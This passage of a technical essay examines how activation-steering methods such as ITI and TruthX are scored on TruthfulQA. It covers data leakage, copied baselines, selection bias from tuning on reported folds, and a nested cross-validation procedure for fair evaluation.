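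Any leak here could only have raised the ITI score and narrowed TruthX's 33-point lead, so it cannot explain that lead. A poorly matched baseline might explain part of it. Zhang and colleagues tuned TruthX on validation questions but ran ITI at the strength likenneth had built into the checkpoint. Li and colleagues had found a gain of almost 12 points for ITI on LLaMA-7B in two-fold cross-validation. ITI may suit Llama-2-7B-Chat less well, or this checkpoint may be a poor example of the method. Refitting ITI on TruthX's folds and tuning its strength on the same validation questions would have removed both the possible leak and the unequal tuning.

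The same comparison has a different defect in two other rows, those for supervised fine-tuning and Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that finds a truth direction from paired activations. Zhang and colleagues present Llama-2-7B-Chat as the baseline for the whole comparison, but the figures in these rows are identical to those Li and colleagues had published for LLaMA-7B, an older model without chat training. The figures are 36.1% True\*Info and 24.2% MC1 for fine-tuning, and 33.4% and 26.2% for CCS.

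Arithmetic supports the match. With 817 questions, a score can only change in steps of about 0.12 points. The 47.10% truthfulness figure for fine-tuning doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions, since 384 truthful answers would give 47.00% and 385 would give 47.12%. The figures for the unedited model, the ITI checkpoint and TruthX all do. The informativeness figures in the two copied rows, 76.65% and 96.25%, exactly equal True\*Info divided by the truthfulness score, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues calculated them from the published numbers.

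Copying a published baseline is common, and harmless if the model and protocol are the same, but here both differed. Li and colleagues used 5% of the benchmark for the fine-tuning result and two-fold cross-validation for CCS. Compared with Llama-2-7B-Chat's MC1 of 34.64%, the fine-tuning result looks like a ten-point drop. LLaMA-7B starts much lower, at 27.5% under IBM's prompt and scoring, so the real drop was probably a few points. CCS appears to add 1.5 points of True\*Info, but it added 2.9 on the model it was originally tested on.

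### How much a steering direction can memorise

The weak ITI baseline raises the question of how much information a steering direction can retain about the answers it was fitted on. For a difference of means, a short calculation gives a rough estimate.

Suppose the activations on true answers scatter around a mean $\mu_T$, so that answer $i$ has activation $x_i = \mu_T + \varepsilon_i$. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever is peculiar to that answer. It has $D$ dimensions, with mean zero and variance $s^2$ in each, and it is independent from one answer to the next. False answers scatter in the same way around $\mu_F$, with noise $\eta_j$. With $n$ answers in each class, the difference of means is

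$$\theta = (\mu_T - \mu_F) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\varepsilon_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\eta_j .$$

Now project the noise of one fitted true answer onto this direction. One of the terms in the first sum is that answer's own noise, and it contributes

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\varepsilon_i\cdot\varepsilon_i, \qquad \text{with expected value} \qquad \frac{D s^2}{n}.$$

Every other term averages to zero, because $\varepsilon_i$ is unrelated to the other answers' noise. A new true answer has no term in the sum, so its noise projects to zero on average. Fitted true answers therefore project further along the direction than new ones by $Ds^2/n$ on average, and fitted false answers project further back by the same amount. This gap grows with the number of dimensions, because each answer has more ways to differ from the others, and shrinks with the number of answers, because each contributes less to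 the direction. ITI later rescales $\theta$ to length one, which multiplies every projection by the same factor and does not affect the comparison.

To see how much the excess matters, suppose also that the noise is Gaussian and the two class means are a distance $s$ apart. The last two columns below give the share of answers that $\theta$ would correctly classify as true or false, with the threshold halfway between the two average projections.

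| Case | $D$ | $n$ | $Ds^2/n$, in units of $s^2$ | Fitted answers sorted correctly | New answers sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention head, all 817 questions | 128 | 2,614 | 0.05 | 70% | 68% |
| One attention head, about 40 questions | 128 | 128 | 1.0 | 81% | 61% |
| A whole layer, one answer pair from each of 408 questions | 4,096 | 408 | 10 | 99% | 54% |

A head in LLaMA-7B has 128 dimensions, and 817 questions with an average of 3.2 true answers each supply about 2,614 true answers. There are more false answers, so each of those counts for slightly less. In that case the direction contains almost no information about any single answer. In the last case it separates the answers it was fitted on almost perfectly but does little better than chance on new ones.

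Memory is easier to exploit when sorting answers than when steering. An edit like ITI adds the same vector for every question, so a trace of one answer can help only if the model happens to respond to it on that question. The trace is also faint. The cosine between the steering direction and one fitted answer's noise is 0.004 in the first case and 0.03 in the last, where 1 would mean they pointed the same way. The difference between 99% and 54% therefore doesn't translate into a 45-point gap on TruthfulQA, but it does mean that testing how well a whole-layer direction separates its own fitting data is almost uninformative.

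The calculation rests on assumptions that real activations break. The most obvious is independence, because all the answers to a question share its wording and often one another's. Suppose each question has $m$ true answers whose noise has correlation $\rho$ with each other and $\rho'$ with the noise of the false answers to the same question. If every question has the same number of answers in each class, the excess becomes

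$$\frac{D s^2}{n}\,\bigl[\,1 + (m-1)\rho - m\rho'\,\bigr].$$

If the answers share only the question's wording, the two correlations are equal and the bracket shrinks to $1-\rho$, because whatever the question contributes to both classes cancels in the subtraction. If instead the true answers are near-copies of one another and have nothing in common with the false ones, the bracket grows to $m$, and the first case in the table rises from 0.05 to 0.16, which is still small.

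If the noise varies more in some dimensions than in others, the excess is the total variance divided by $n$, and the percentages in the table no longer hold. Equal variance is certainly a simplification, because Li and colleagues thought their probe directions steered poorly because activations spread further in some directions than in others.

The calculation also covers only the direction. The heads and strength of a full-data checkpoint may have been chosen on the same questions, and a trained network can memorise far more than an average can. For TruthX's 1,024-dimensional direction, with 408 answers in each class, the formula gives 2.5. This is probably too low, because Zhang and colleagues fitted the encoder to the same questions.

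With the fold files, an evaluator can measure how much TruthX's score rises when an edit is tested on the questions used to fit it. This takes two runs of the two-fold evaluation, one as intended and one with the files swapped so that each edit is tested on its own fitting questions. In an invented example with halves A and B, the edit fitted on A scores 70% on A and 64% on B, and the edit fitted on B scores 66% on A and 68% on B. The average is 69% on seen questions and 65% on unseen ones, a difference of four points. Someone who swapped the files by accident would therefore report 69% instead of 65%. Differences in difficulty between the halves, or in quality between the edits, cancel because each half and each edit appears once in both averages. The swap can't reveal leakage through the strength or the number of modules, which both edits share.

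### Using a checkpoint of unknown origin

An auditor can start by asking the developer for the edit from each fold and a list of the questions used to fit it. With those, the auditor can score every question using the edit that was fitted without it. For TruthX, Zhang and colleagues have published the fold files, the data file and the answers their edited models generated, so an auditor can also mark those answers again with a different judge. Auditors should record exactly which file they used in each run. The hosting page for one fold file, *TruthX / Llama-2-7b-chat-hf /truthx_model.fold1.pt*, gives a SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

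If the developer doesn't reply, the weights may settle the matter. A baked-in TruthX model has to carry its encoder and decoder with it, and an auditor can compare their weights with those in fold1 and fold2. An exact match would identify the half of the benchmark that is still unseen. For ITI, the edit sits in the bias of each edited layer as

$$b_l = \alpha \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\,(\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h).$$

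The auditor can recover $b_l$ by subtracting the original model's bias, if it has one, then refit ITI on each plausible set of questions (all 817, or either half of a published split) and see which refit reproduces $b_l$. A close match is good evidence that the checkpoint was fitted on that set, but failure to match proves little, since a different prompt format or random split would also change the result.

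Refitting is often less work than finding out what data a released checkpoint was fitted on, and it gives a clean score whatever the original developer did. For ITI, it takes little more than running a few thousand answers through the model once. The person refitting chooses the split and keeps the test half out of everything, including the choice of heads and strength. Copying 48 heads and a strength of 15 from jujipotle would reintroduce a little leakage, because those values came from TruthfulQA questions.

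If a checkpoint can't be refitted, for instance because nobody released the code, it can still be tested fairly on other data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, ran TruthX on question sets such as TriviaQA. A TruthfulQA score for such a checkpoint should appear in a report only with a note that the edit may have been fitted on the benchmark's questions, and not in a column beside cross-validated results.

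The same caution applies to anything built from the checkpoint. A model fine-tuned from baked-in weights starts with the edit inside it, even if the new developer never used TruthfulQA. Edits can also be transferred between models. Zhang and colleagues applied TruthX edits trained on one model directly to others from the same family and found that they improved truthfulness there too. A developer who reuses an edit in this way has to exclude the questions it was fitted on from the test.

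## Choosing heads, layers and strength on the folds that are reported

A developer can derive every steering direction without using the questions that test it and still report an inflated score. Suppose the developer runs two-fold cross-validation on TruthfulQA for 50 combinations of head count and strength, then reports the highest of the 50 averages. This is fold reuse, because the developer used the same folds to choose the setting and to score it. Wainer and Cawley (2018) call this procedure "flat cross-validation" in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*.

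The winning average is therefore subject to selection bias, since part of its lead may come from luck with these particular 817 questions.

The same problem arises in conformal prediction, a technique for attaching error guarantees to a model's predictions. The guarantee depends on the calibration examples being exchangeable with new ones, meaning that swapping them would not change any probabilities. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that tuning on the calibration examples breaks this exchangeability. Likewise, in fold reuse, the 817 questions are no longer a fair sample once they have been used to choose the winning settings.

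### The best of several noisy scores

Let $p_j$ be the true score of setting $j$, the share of questions it would get right if the supply of similar questions were unlimited. The developer measures $S_j = p_j + e_j$, where the error $e_j$ comes from having only 817 questions and averages zero. If $j^*$ is the setting with the highest measured score, the bias in the reported figure is

$$E[S_{j^*} - p_{j^*}] = E[e_{j^*}].$$

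This would be zero for a setting chosen in advance, but it is positive for the winning setting, because a setting is more likely to win when chance error raises its score.

The calculation is easiest when all $m$ settings are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal, with standard error $\sigma$. The winner is then simply the setting with the largest error, and

$$\text{bias} = E[\max(e_1, \dots, e_m)] = \sigma\,a_m,$$

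where $a_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two settings, 1.54 for ten, 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000. Since $a_m$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln m}$, it grows slowly, and a search twenty times as large as 50 settings adds less than half as much bias again.

At 35% accuracy on 817 questions,

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{817}} \approx 0.017,$$

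or 1.7 points. The best of 50 equally good, independent settings will therefore look about 3.8 points better than it is. If the developer picks a separate winner for each test fold, using that fold's own scores, each choice rests on half as many questions and the bias rises to 5.3 points.

Some upward error is almost certain. Varma and Simon (2006) point out in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* that if each score is equally likely to be too high or too low, the best of $m$ independent scores is too high with probability $1 - (1/2)^m$. For ten settings, this probability is 99.9%.

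### Why similar settings cause less bias

The settings in a real sweep are far from independent, because they all answer the same questions. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy ones, every score goes up together. Suppose the errors of any two settings have correlation $\rho$. Each error then splits into a shared part and a private part,

$$e_j = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_j\right),$$

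with all the $Z$s independent and standard normal. The shared luck $Z_0$ raises or lowers every score equally, so it has no influence on which setting wins. Only the private part matters, and the bias becomes $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;a_m$. With a correlation of 0.9, the 3.8 points shrink to about 1.2.

| Settings tried | Bias if $\rho = 0$ | Bias if $\rho = 0.5$ | Bias if $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
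| 5 | 1.9 points | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 2.6 points | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 50 | 3.8 points | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 5.4 points | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |

Anyone with the answers to each question can estimate the correlation. If two settings have the same accuracy $p$, and exactly one of them is right on a share $d$ of the questions, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}.$$

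At 35% accuracy, a correlation of 0.9 means that the two settings disagree on about 37 of the 817 questions, while unrelated settings would disagree on about 372. Writing the bias formula in terms of the average rate of disagreement, $d$, removes $p$ and leaves $a_m\sqrt{d/2n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions. An auditor needs only $d$ and the number of settings.

Answers differ on few questions between neighbouring strengths. A strength of 16 pushes the same heads in the same directions as a strength of 15, only 7% further, so an answer changes only if the model was already close to giving a different one. A new prompt changes the text before every question and can alter answers throughout the benchmark. In an invented example, answers differ on 20 questions between strengths of 15 and 16 and on 160 between two prompts, giving correlations of 0.95 and 0.57. Comparing ten prompts would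 then cause almost three times as much bias as comparing ten strengths. Changing the heads or layers probably causes an amount of bias between the two.

All these figures assume that the settings are equally good, which is close to the worst case. If the true scores of two settings differ by $\Delta$, and the difference between their errors has standard deviation $\tau$, the bias is $\tau\,\varphi(\Delta/\tau)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. With a correlation of 0.9, $\tau$ is about 0.75 points. The bias is then 0.3 points if the two settings are equally good, but only 0.04 if one is 1.5 points better, because the better one would nearly always be selected anyway. Strengths so high that the model mostly declines to comment therefore add little to the bias, even though they make the sweep larger.

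### Partial overlap, and the case of ITI

The sweep in which Li and colleagues chose ITI's head count and strength involved much less overlap than full fold reuse. Of its 81 questions, about 40 served to fit directions and only about 41 to score the candidate settings. When $k$ of $n$ scored questions helped to choose the setting, and the score on those $k$ is too high by $b$ points, the overall score is too high by

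$$\frac{k}{n}\,b.$$

If the 41 questions stayed in the final evaluation, ten points of optimism on them would add 0.5 points overall.

Ten points is a reasonable guess for the bias on only 41 validation questions. The standard error is 7.4 points, so the best of 50 settings would score 5 points too high if the settings' scores had a correlation of 0.9, and 17 points too high if they were independent. Averaged over the whole benchmark, the bias is between 0.3 and 0.8 points. In general, if $k$ of the $n$ benchmark questions are used to choose the setting, the bias is $\sqrt{k/n}$ times what it would be if all $n$ were used, because a smaller validation set gives noisier scores but makes up less of the benchmark. Li and colleagues averaged the sweep over five random seeds. If each seed drew different validation questions, up to 205 could have been used to choose the setting, and the bias would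 rise to between 0.6 and 1.9 points.

ITI's gains are far too large to explain this way. Even if tuning alone had turned all 41 answers from false and uninformative to true and informative, Alpaca's score would have risen by only about 8 points, and it actually rose by 32.6. The sweep used LLaMA-7B, so Alpaca's answers may not have influenced the setting.

The 11.8-point gain on LLaMA-7B comes from a second search, run to compare directions, in which the difference of means did best at a strength of 20 instead of 15. Li and colleagues describe this search as like the first, which would limit it to a small part of the benchmark. If they instead used the two-fold scores, they chose the strength on the same full folds they reported. Choosing among ten strengths this way would account for about 0.8 points of the gain if the scores at different strengths had a correlation of 0.9, or 2.6 points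 if they were independent.

Small gains are more vulnerable to this bias. For example, REAL's codebook size was the best of five on what were evidently its 409 test questions. Each size can lead to a different choice of heads, so their scores may be much less correlated than those of neighbouring strengths. If the errors were independent, picking the best of five would add 2.8 points, which is most of the 3.6-point gain on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and just under half of the 6.1-point gain on Qwen2.5-7B. The same size scored best on both models, which suggests that some of its advantage is real.

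A developer can also choose between random seeds. In an appendix, Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.0495 for ITI's True\*Info over five runs on LLaMA-7B. The column heading says percent, but the entries must be fractions, because the multiple-choice entry beside it, 0.00435, would otherwise be smaller than any variation a single question could cause. The True\*Info figure is therefore about 5 points. Anyone who ran five seeds and reported the best would overstate ITI's average result by about 5.8 points, which is more than the overstatement from choosing the best of 50 strengths. Nothing suggests that Li and colleagues did this. A developer should also compare settings under the same seeds, because otherwise a lucky split can decide which setting wins.

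### Evidence from classification studies

Cancer researchers met this problem in the early 2000s, when microarrays let them measure thousands of genes per tissue sample but they had only a few dozen samples. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, re-examined claims that two or three genes could identify a tumour almost perfectly. They had 62 colon samples, 40 of them tumours, with 2,000 genes measured in each. When they picked genes using all the samples and then cross-validated the classifier, three genes gave an error rate of 6.5%. The error rate was about 15% when they picked the genes again in each fold, using only the training samples. On 72 leukaemia samples, the same change raised the error rate from zero to about 5%.

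They then shuffled the tumour and normal labels of the colon samples at random, so that no gene could predict them. When they used all the samples to pick 128 genes, the cross-validated error was still close to zero, and with eight genes it was about 10%. When they repeated the selection inside each fold, the estimated error was between 40% and 45%, as it should be for random labels.

A developer could repeat the mistake seen in the gene studies by ranking LLaMA-7B's 1,024 attention heads on all 817 questions and then cross-validating only the directions. The resulting bias would probably be smaller than in those studies, because there are more questions than tissue samples and adding a vector to a model exploits chance patterns less directly than classifying samples does.

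*A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* treats this as the more severe of two kinds of leakage. The less severe kind is fold reuse, in which the developer builds candidate gene sets from training data alone but uses the validation folds to choose the best one.

Varma and Simon measured the effect of fold reuse alone. They generated at least 1,000 artificial datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 features of pure noise, so any classifier's true error was 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and repeated all the other fitting inside each fold, so choosing the tuning parameters was the only leak. The winning settings had an average cross-validated error of 37.8% for the classifier with one tuning parameter and 41.7% for the one with two. On 20,000 new samples, both were wrong half the time. In more than a fifth of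 the datasets, the error estimate was over 20 points too low.

For 40 samples, the first classifier's average bias of 12.2 points is about 1.5 standard errors, roughly what the formula gives for the best of ten independent settings. On TruthfulQA's 817 questions, 1.5 standard errors would be 2.6 points. TruthfulQA is small for a benchmark, but it is twenty times the size of these datasets, so the biases measured on them don't apply directly to it.

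A small sample does not by itself inflate accuracy estimates. Varma and Simon kept the sample size fixed, but *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* reports simulations that varied it. Accuracy on random data stayed at chance for every sample size with a separate test set or nested cross-validation. It rose above chance only when the validation method pooled training and test data.

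Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that heavy tuning can also make the chosen setting worse. They drew 1,000 training sets of 64 points from a known distribution and used an optimiser to adjust a classifier's settings to reduce its cross-validated error. The cross-validated error fell at every step, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, as the settings started to fit noise in the sample.

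They also tested a practice much like the usual sweep over heads and strength, in which the researcher tunes once on all the data in a "preliminary study", then cross-validates with the settings fixed. Compared with tuning separately in each fold, this made the error rate look lower on all 13 benchmark datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, with a median of 0.2. The classifier had only two numbers to tune, as ITI does.

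A bias of this size matters most when methods are close. Cawley and Talbot compared three classifiers that were nearly tied under a sound protocol, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08 over 13 datasets. They then rescored the first using a popular shortcut, which tunes on five random splits of the data and uses the median setting for every split. Its average rank improved to 1.23, while the other two worsened to 2.38, and the difference was statistically significant. Applying the shortcut to all three classifiers didn't restore the tie, because it helped the first one most (1.54 against 2.23 for each of the others). Reused test samples were only part of the cause. The shortcut also lowered error rates on artificial data with no reuse, since the median of five settings is more reliable than a single setting.

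Choosing between methods can cause more bias than tuning any one of them. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, applied 124 variants of ten classification methods to cancer data with shuffled labels. On the colon data, the median error over all variants was 43%, but the best variant in each run had a median error of 31%. On a prostate dataset, the figures were 52% and 41%. Choosing among the ten methods caused most of the bias, and tuning added only a moderate amount. This fits the formula, because different methods tend to make different mistakes, so their scores are less correlated. For activation edits, this suggests that trying several ways of computing a direction, or several places to apply it, is a greater concern than trying many strengths.

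### When tuning does little harm

Wainer and Cawley (a co-author of the 2010 study) later argued that researchers often worry too much about fold reuse. They compared 12 classification algorithms, each with one to three parameters to tune, on 115 datasets. On half of each dataset, they chose the best algorithm once with fold reuse and once with nested cross-validation, which keeps the test fold out of every choice. They then measured how well each choice performed on the other half.

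The two procedures chose the same algorithm 62% of the time, compared with the 8% expected by chance. When they differed, it made little practical difference, because the average gap in accuracy between the two choices was smaller than the ordinary error in estimating either one. For someone who just wants a good classifier, reusing folds is usually good enough and takes much less computation.

This result concerns the quality of the choice and does not support using the winning score as an estimate. Wainer and Cawley also exclude researchers who want to show that one algorithm is better than another. Fold reuse can change how algorithms rank. In their own rankings, gradient boosting came first under fold reuse but third under nested cross-validation, and they suspect this is because it had one more parameter to tune than its closest rivals.

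A company choosing a strength for its own model can therefore reasonably take the best one from a sweep. A paper that reports the sweep's top score as the edit's gain needs a stronger argument. The bias will be small if there were few settings, they mostly gave the same answers, and there were many questions. Sweeps over head count and strength usually meet the first two conditions. The third is easier to meet in image recognition. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that papers on the ImageNet benchmark have to report validation scores because its test labels are not public. But ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, and at 80% accuracy the best of 50 independent settings would score only 0.4 points too high.

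The argument does not hold for edits with many adjustable parts. Choosing one of five strengths for each of four layers gives 625 combinations, which differ from one another more than 625 values of a single strength would. Cawley and Talbot tested a comparable change by replacing a classifier's single width parameter with one for each input feature. The more flexible version scored better on the tuning criterion for all 13 datasets but had higher test error on nine of them.

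### Unequal tuning

Fold reuse does the most damage to comparisons when the new method gets more tuning than its baselines. If the developer tries $m$ settings of the new method and $m'$ of the baseline, and both sets of scores have the same correlation, the lead is too large by

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,(a_m - a_{m'}).$$

If a method is tried at 50 settings and its baseline at only one, choosing the best setting on the reported folds inflates the method's advantage by 1.2 points when the settings' errors have a correlation of 0.9, and by 3.8 points when the errors are independent. Trying ten settings for the baseline would reduce the inflation to 0.4 and 1.2 points, respectively.

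An untuned baseline also performs worse than it could, which adds to the lead over it even if the final test uses only new questions. Keeping the test folds out of tuning, as nested cross-validation does, removes the selection bias but not this part of the lead.

The best strength can vary a great deal between methods, and it ranged from 5 to 20 when Li and colleagues searched separately for each one. Editing every head worked best at 5 and scored 35.4% True\*Info, while editing only the selected heads worked best at 20 and scored 42.3%. Running both at 20 would have exaggerated the benefit of selecting heads.

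Later papers can easily tune ITI less carefully than this. IBM's steering toolkit lists 48 heads and a strength of 15 as the ITI paper's defaults for LLaMA-7B. A developer could run ITI with these values on a newer model while tuning a new method on that model, and some of the new method's lead would then come from the difference in tuning.

Equal numbers of trials do not guarantee a fair comparison either. A method with more adjustable parts can fit more of the chance patterns in the same questions, as gradient boosting probably did in Wainer and Cawley's rankings. Much of the tuning may also happen before the sweep begins. Boulesteix and Strobl warn that researchers who propose a new method often adjust its features on the same datasets they later use to compare it with others. The baseline gets no such advantage because its design was fixed before the project started. To judge a lead of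 one or two points, a reader needs to know how many versions of each method the developer tried, including abandoned ones, and which questions the developer used to choose between them.

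## Splitting the questions and running nested cross-validation

A test fold gives a fair score only if it shares nothing with the development questions, so the developer has to split the questions correctly before running nested cross-validation.

### Dividing the benchmark

All the reference answers to a TruthfulQA question belong in the same fold. They also belong on the same side of every split inside the development set, including the small one that ITI uses to rank heads.

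Some questions are near-copies of others. In the list that Li and colleagues print in their appendix, "Where does it rain literally all the time?" and "Where does it never ever stop raining?" have the same reference answer. Two questions that compare winter in New York with winter in London and in Paris also share an answer. If one question in such a pair helps to compute the edit and the other is used to test it, the test question is hardly new. The 817 questions form 333,336 pairs, too many to read by hand, but a text-embedding model can sort them by similarity, and a person can then read the closest few hundred. The developer puts related questions into groups and assigns each group to a single fold, placing the largest groups first so that the folds stay about equal in size.

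Deciding which questions are related takes some judgement. Grouping them by the fact at issue makes more sense than grouping them by a phrase in their reference answers. It puts the two questions about endless rain together and keeps the questions about broken mirrors and ladders apart. Many questions about superstitions have the reference answer that nothing in particular happens, so grouping by that phrase would merge much of the category.

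Activations can also contain duplicates. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, from May 2026, describes a control experiment that fine-tuned two copies of a model on random data unrelated to honesty, then trained a probe to tell their activations apart. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC suspiciously close to 1. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging activations over short or formulaic answers had produced some identical or nearly identical vectors, which were split across folds. The probe could do well by matching a test vector to its copy in the training data. The fix was to label each cluster of duplicates and keep it in one fold.

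Grouping closed this leak but did not lower the AUC, which stayed between about 0.99 and 1.00 in all five model architectures because fine-tuning itself leaves a strong trace in the activations, whatever the data. A near-perfect score is therefore a reason to look for duplicates, but not proof that they caused it. In the main experiment, which compared models trained on right and wrong answers, grouping by question lowered the AUC by at most 0.0192. Rewording the questions lowered it to between 0.52 and 0.59, although those tests may have used a slightly different fine-tuning set-up. Grouped folds cannot detect this weakness, because the questions in every fold keep their original wording.

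Few-shot examples taken from TruthfulQA also have to stay out of the test folds. The developer can remove them and their near-copies before splitting, or keep all 817 questions in the test by drawing new examples from the development questions in each fold. The same rule applies to baselines, because few-shot prompting can be hard to beat. With examples from TruthfulQA in the prompt, LLaMA-7B reached 49.5% True\*Info in Li and colleagues' comparison, against 43.5% for ITI fitted on 5% of the questions.

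Random folds test an edit on new questions about familiar topics. To test it on new topics, a developer can put each of the 38 categories entirely in one fold. Li and colleagues found that ITI improved most categories and that no single one accounted for the gain, but their edits had usually been developed with other questions from the same category. If an edit gained 12 points with random folds but only 5 with whole categories held out, more than half of its gain would depend on having used the same topics in development. The categories are too small to judge one by one. For example, ITI turned eight of the 22 answers about superstitions from false to true, and five of the 17 about weather, where it also turned one from true to false. The random split, grouped by question, is better for the main result because it is closer to what other papers report, and the category split can serve as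 a second test.

### The algorithm

In *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) describe nested cross-validation as ordinary cross-validation of a larger procedure. Here, that procedure takes a set of questions, does all its tuning on them, and returns one finished edit. Li and colleagues' protocol for ITI already ranked heads and computed directions within each development half. The version below also chooses the number of heads $K$ and the strength $\alpha$ on the development data. It uses five outer folds, four inner folds and a fixed list of $(K, \alpha)$ pairs.

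1. Divide the question groups into five outer folds, $T_1$ to $T_5$.
2. For each outer fold $T_k$, let the development set $D_k$ be all the other questions, and carry out steps 3 to 7.
3. Divide $D_k$ into four inner folds, again by group.
4. For each inner fold $V$, let $F$ be the other three inner folds.
   - Split $F$ by group in the ratio 4:1. Train a probe for every head on the larger part, and rank the heads by the probes' accuracy on the smaller part.
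   - Compute each head's steering direction and scale from all of $F$.
   - For each setting, edit the top $K$ heads at strength $\alpha$, generate an answer to every question in $V$, and mark it.
5. For each setting, pool the marks from the four inner folds and compute True\*Info. Choose the best setting.
6. Refit on all development questions: rank the heads and compute the directions and scales as in step 4, with $D_k$ in place of $F$.
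7. Apply the chosen setting, generate one answer to every question in $T_k$, and mark it. Run no other setting on $T_k$.
8. Pool the marks from all five outer folds, compute the score, and subtract the unedited model's score on the same questions.

Step 8 pools the marks because True\*Info is a product. Suppose answers are 60% truthful and 90% informative in one fold, and 40% truthful and 70% informative in another fold of the same size. Averaging the two products gives 41%, while multiplying the pooled shares gives 40%. The difference is small, but the developer should compute the unedited model's score the same way.

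A simple check catches many leaks in the code. The developer fixes the folds and random seeds, replaces the questions and answers in $T_k$ with nonsense, and runs steps 3 to 6 again. If any head, direction, scale or setting in the new edit differs from the original, information from the test fold is reaching the edit. The check cannot detect a value that someone copied into the code after tuning it on TruthfulQA.

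### What it costs, and how to cut the cost

Generating answers is the main expense. With five outer folds, each question belongs to four development sets, and in each of them the inner loop answers it once under every setting. For 30 settings, tuning therefore takes

$$30 \times 817 \times 4 = 98{,}040$$

answers, and the outer folds need only another 817. A non-nested sweep answers each question once under every setting, which makes 24,510. Scoring True\*Info also takes two judgements per answer.

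The number of inner folds has no effect on this total, because each development question falls in exactly one inner fold. More inner folds only add fits, which take little compute for ITI. The developer can record the unedited model's activations once and reuse them for every fit, and all 30 settings can share the same probes and directions. The whole algorithm needs 20 inner fits and 5 refits. For ordinary classifiers, where each setting needs its own fit, Tsamardinos and colleagues count $K^2C + K + 1$ models, including the final one, for $K$ outer folds and $C$ settings, which would come to 756 models here.

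Either of two changes to the folds reduces the number of tuning answers to 24,510, the same as for the non-nested sweep. The first is to use two outer folds, so that each question belongs to only one development set. Li and colleagues could have nested their two-fold evaluation of ITI this way. This leaves only half of the benchmark for learning each edit, but they found that truthfulness levels off after relatively few training questions. The second is to keep five outer folds but validate on only one of the four inner folds. Each setting's validation score then rests on about 163 questions instead of 654, which doubles its standard error. The developer will choose a poor setting more often, but the outer score remains fair because it includes the effect of those choices.

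A multiple-choice screen, which needs neither generation nor a judge, can shorten the list of settings. Keeping the best 10 of 30 settings in each inner loop would leave about 33,000 answers to generate.

However, multiple-choice accuracy is an unreliable guide to written answers. When Li and colleagues fitted ITI on 5% of the questions, LLaMA-7B's True\*Info rose by 13 points, while its multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. When they compared three ways of choosing where to edit, True\*Info varied by almost seven points but multiple-choice accuracy varied by half a point, or about four questions.

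Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that heads with accurate probes had an advantage on multiple choice, but this advantage largely disappeared in written answers once the edits were optimised. A screen should therefore remove only clearly bad settings. It also misses edits so strong that the model declines to answer, but a developer can catch these by generating answers to about 40 development questions.

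Weak settings can also be dropped as results come in. Tsamardinos and colleagues developed a method that resamples the marks collected so far and drops any setting that does worse than the current best in more than 99% of the resamples. On datasets of 500 examples, it typically made tuning two to five times as fast. The final model lost 1.4% of its performance in the worst case and nothing on five of the eight datasets. With 100 examples or fewer, the loss reached 9%, because the method discarded most settings based on only a handful of predictions. They recommend waiting for at least 50 predictions before dropping any settings, and a single inner fold of TruthfulQA supplies 163. If 20 of the 30 settings are dropped after the first inner fold, the number of answers falls by half, to about 49,000.

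### What the score describes

The nested score measures how well the whole procedure, including the tuning, performs with about 654 questions. It should slightly understate the procedure's performance with all 817.

The cross-validated score describes any particular checkpoint less well. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved that, for linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted on many such datasets better than it estimates the error of the model at hand. Given the input data, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the particular model's true error. If chance has made one fitted model worse than usual, its cross-validated error is no more likely to be high.

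Their proof doesn't cover steering directions, and their simulations with logistic regression still showed a weak link with the particular model. The distinction probably matters little for a difference of means over thousands of answers, because different samples of questions lead to similar directions. It could matter more for an edit that uses a trained network, or when the chosen setting varies a lot between samples.

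**When the outer folds disagree.** The selected strengths and heads will often differ across the five outer folds. The nested score is still valid because it measures the whole selection procedure, including this variation. The developer should report the selections to show how stable the procedure is. Strengths of 10, 15, 15, 15 and 20 suggest a broad peak where all of these values work about equally well. If the strengths include both 5 and 30, the developer should check the inner scores, which may be nearly flat or have two separate peaks. The developer can make the selection more stable by taking the weakest strength whose inner score is within one standard error of the best, but must adopt this rule before seeing any outer scores.

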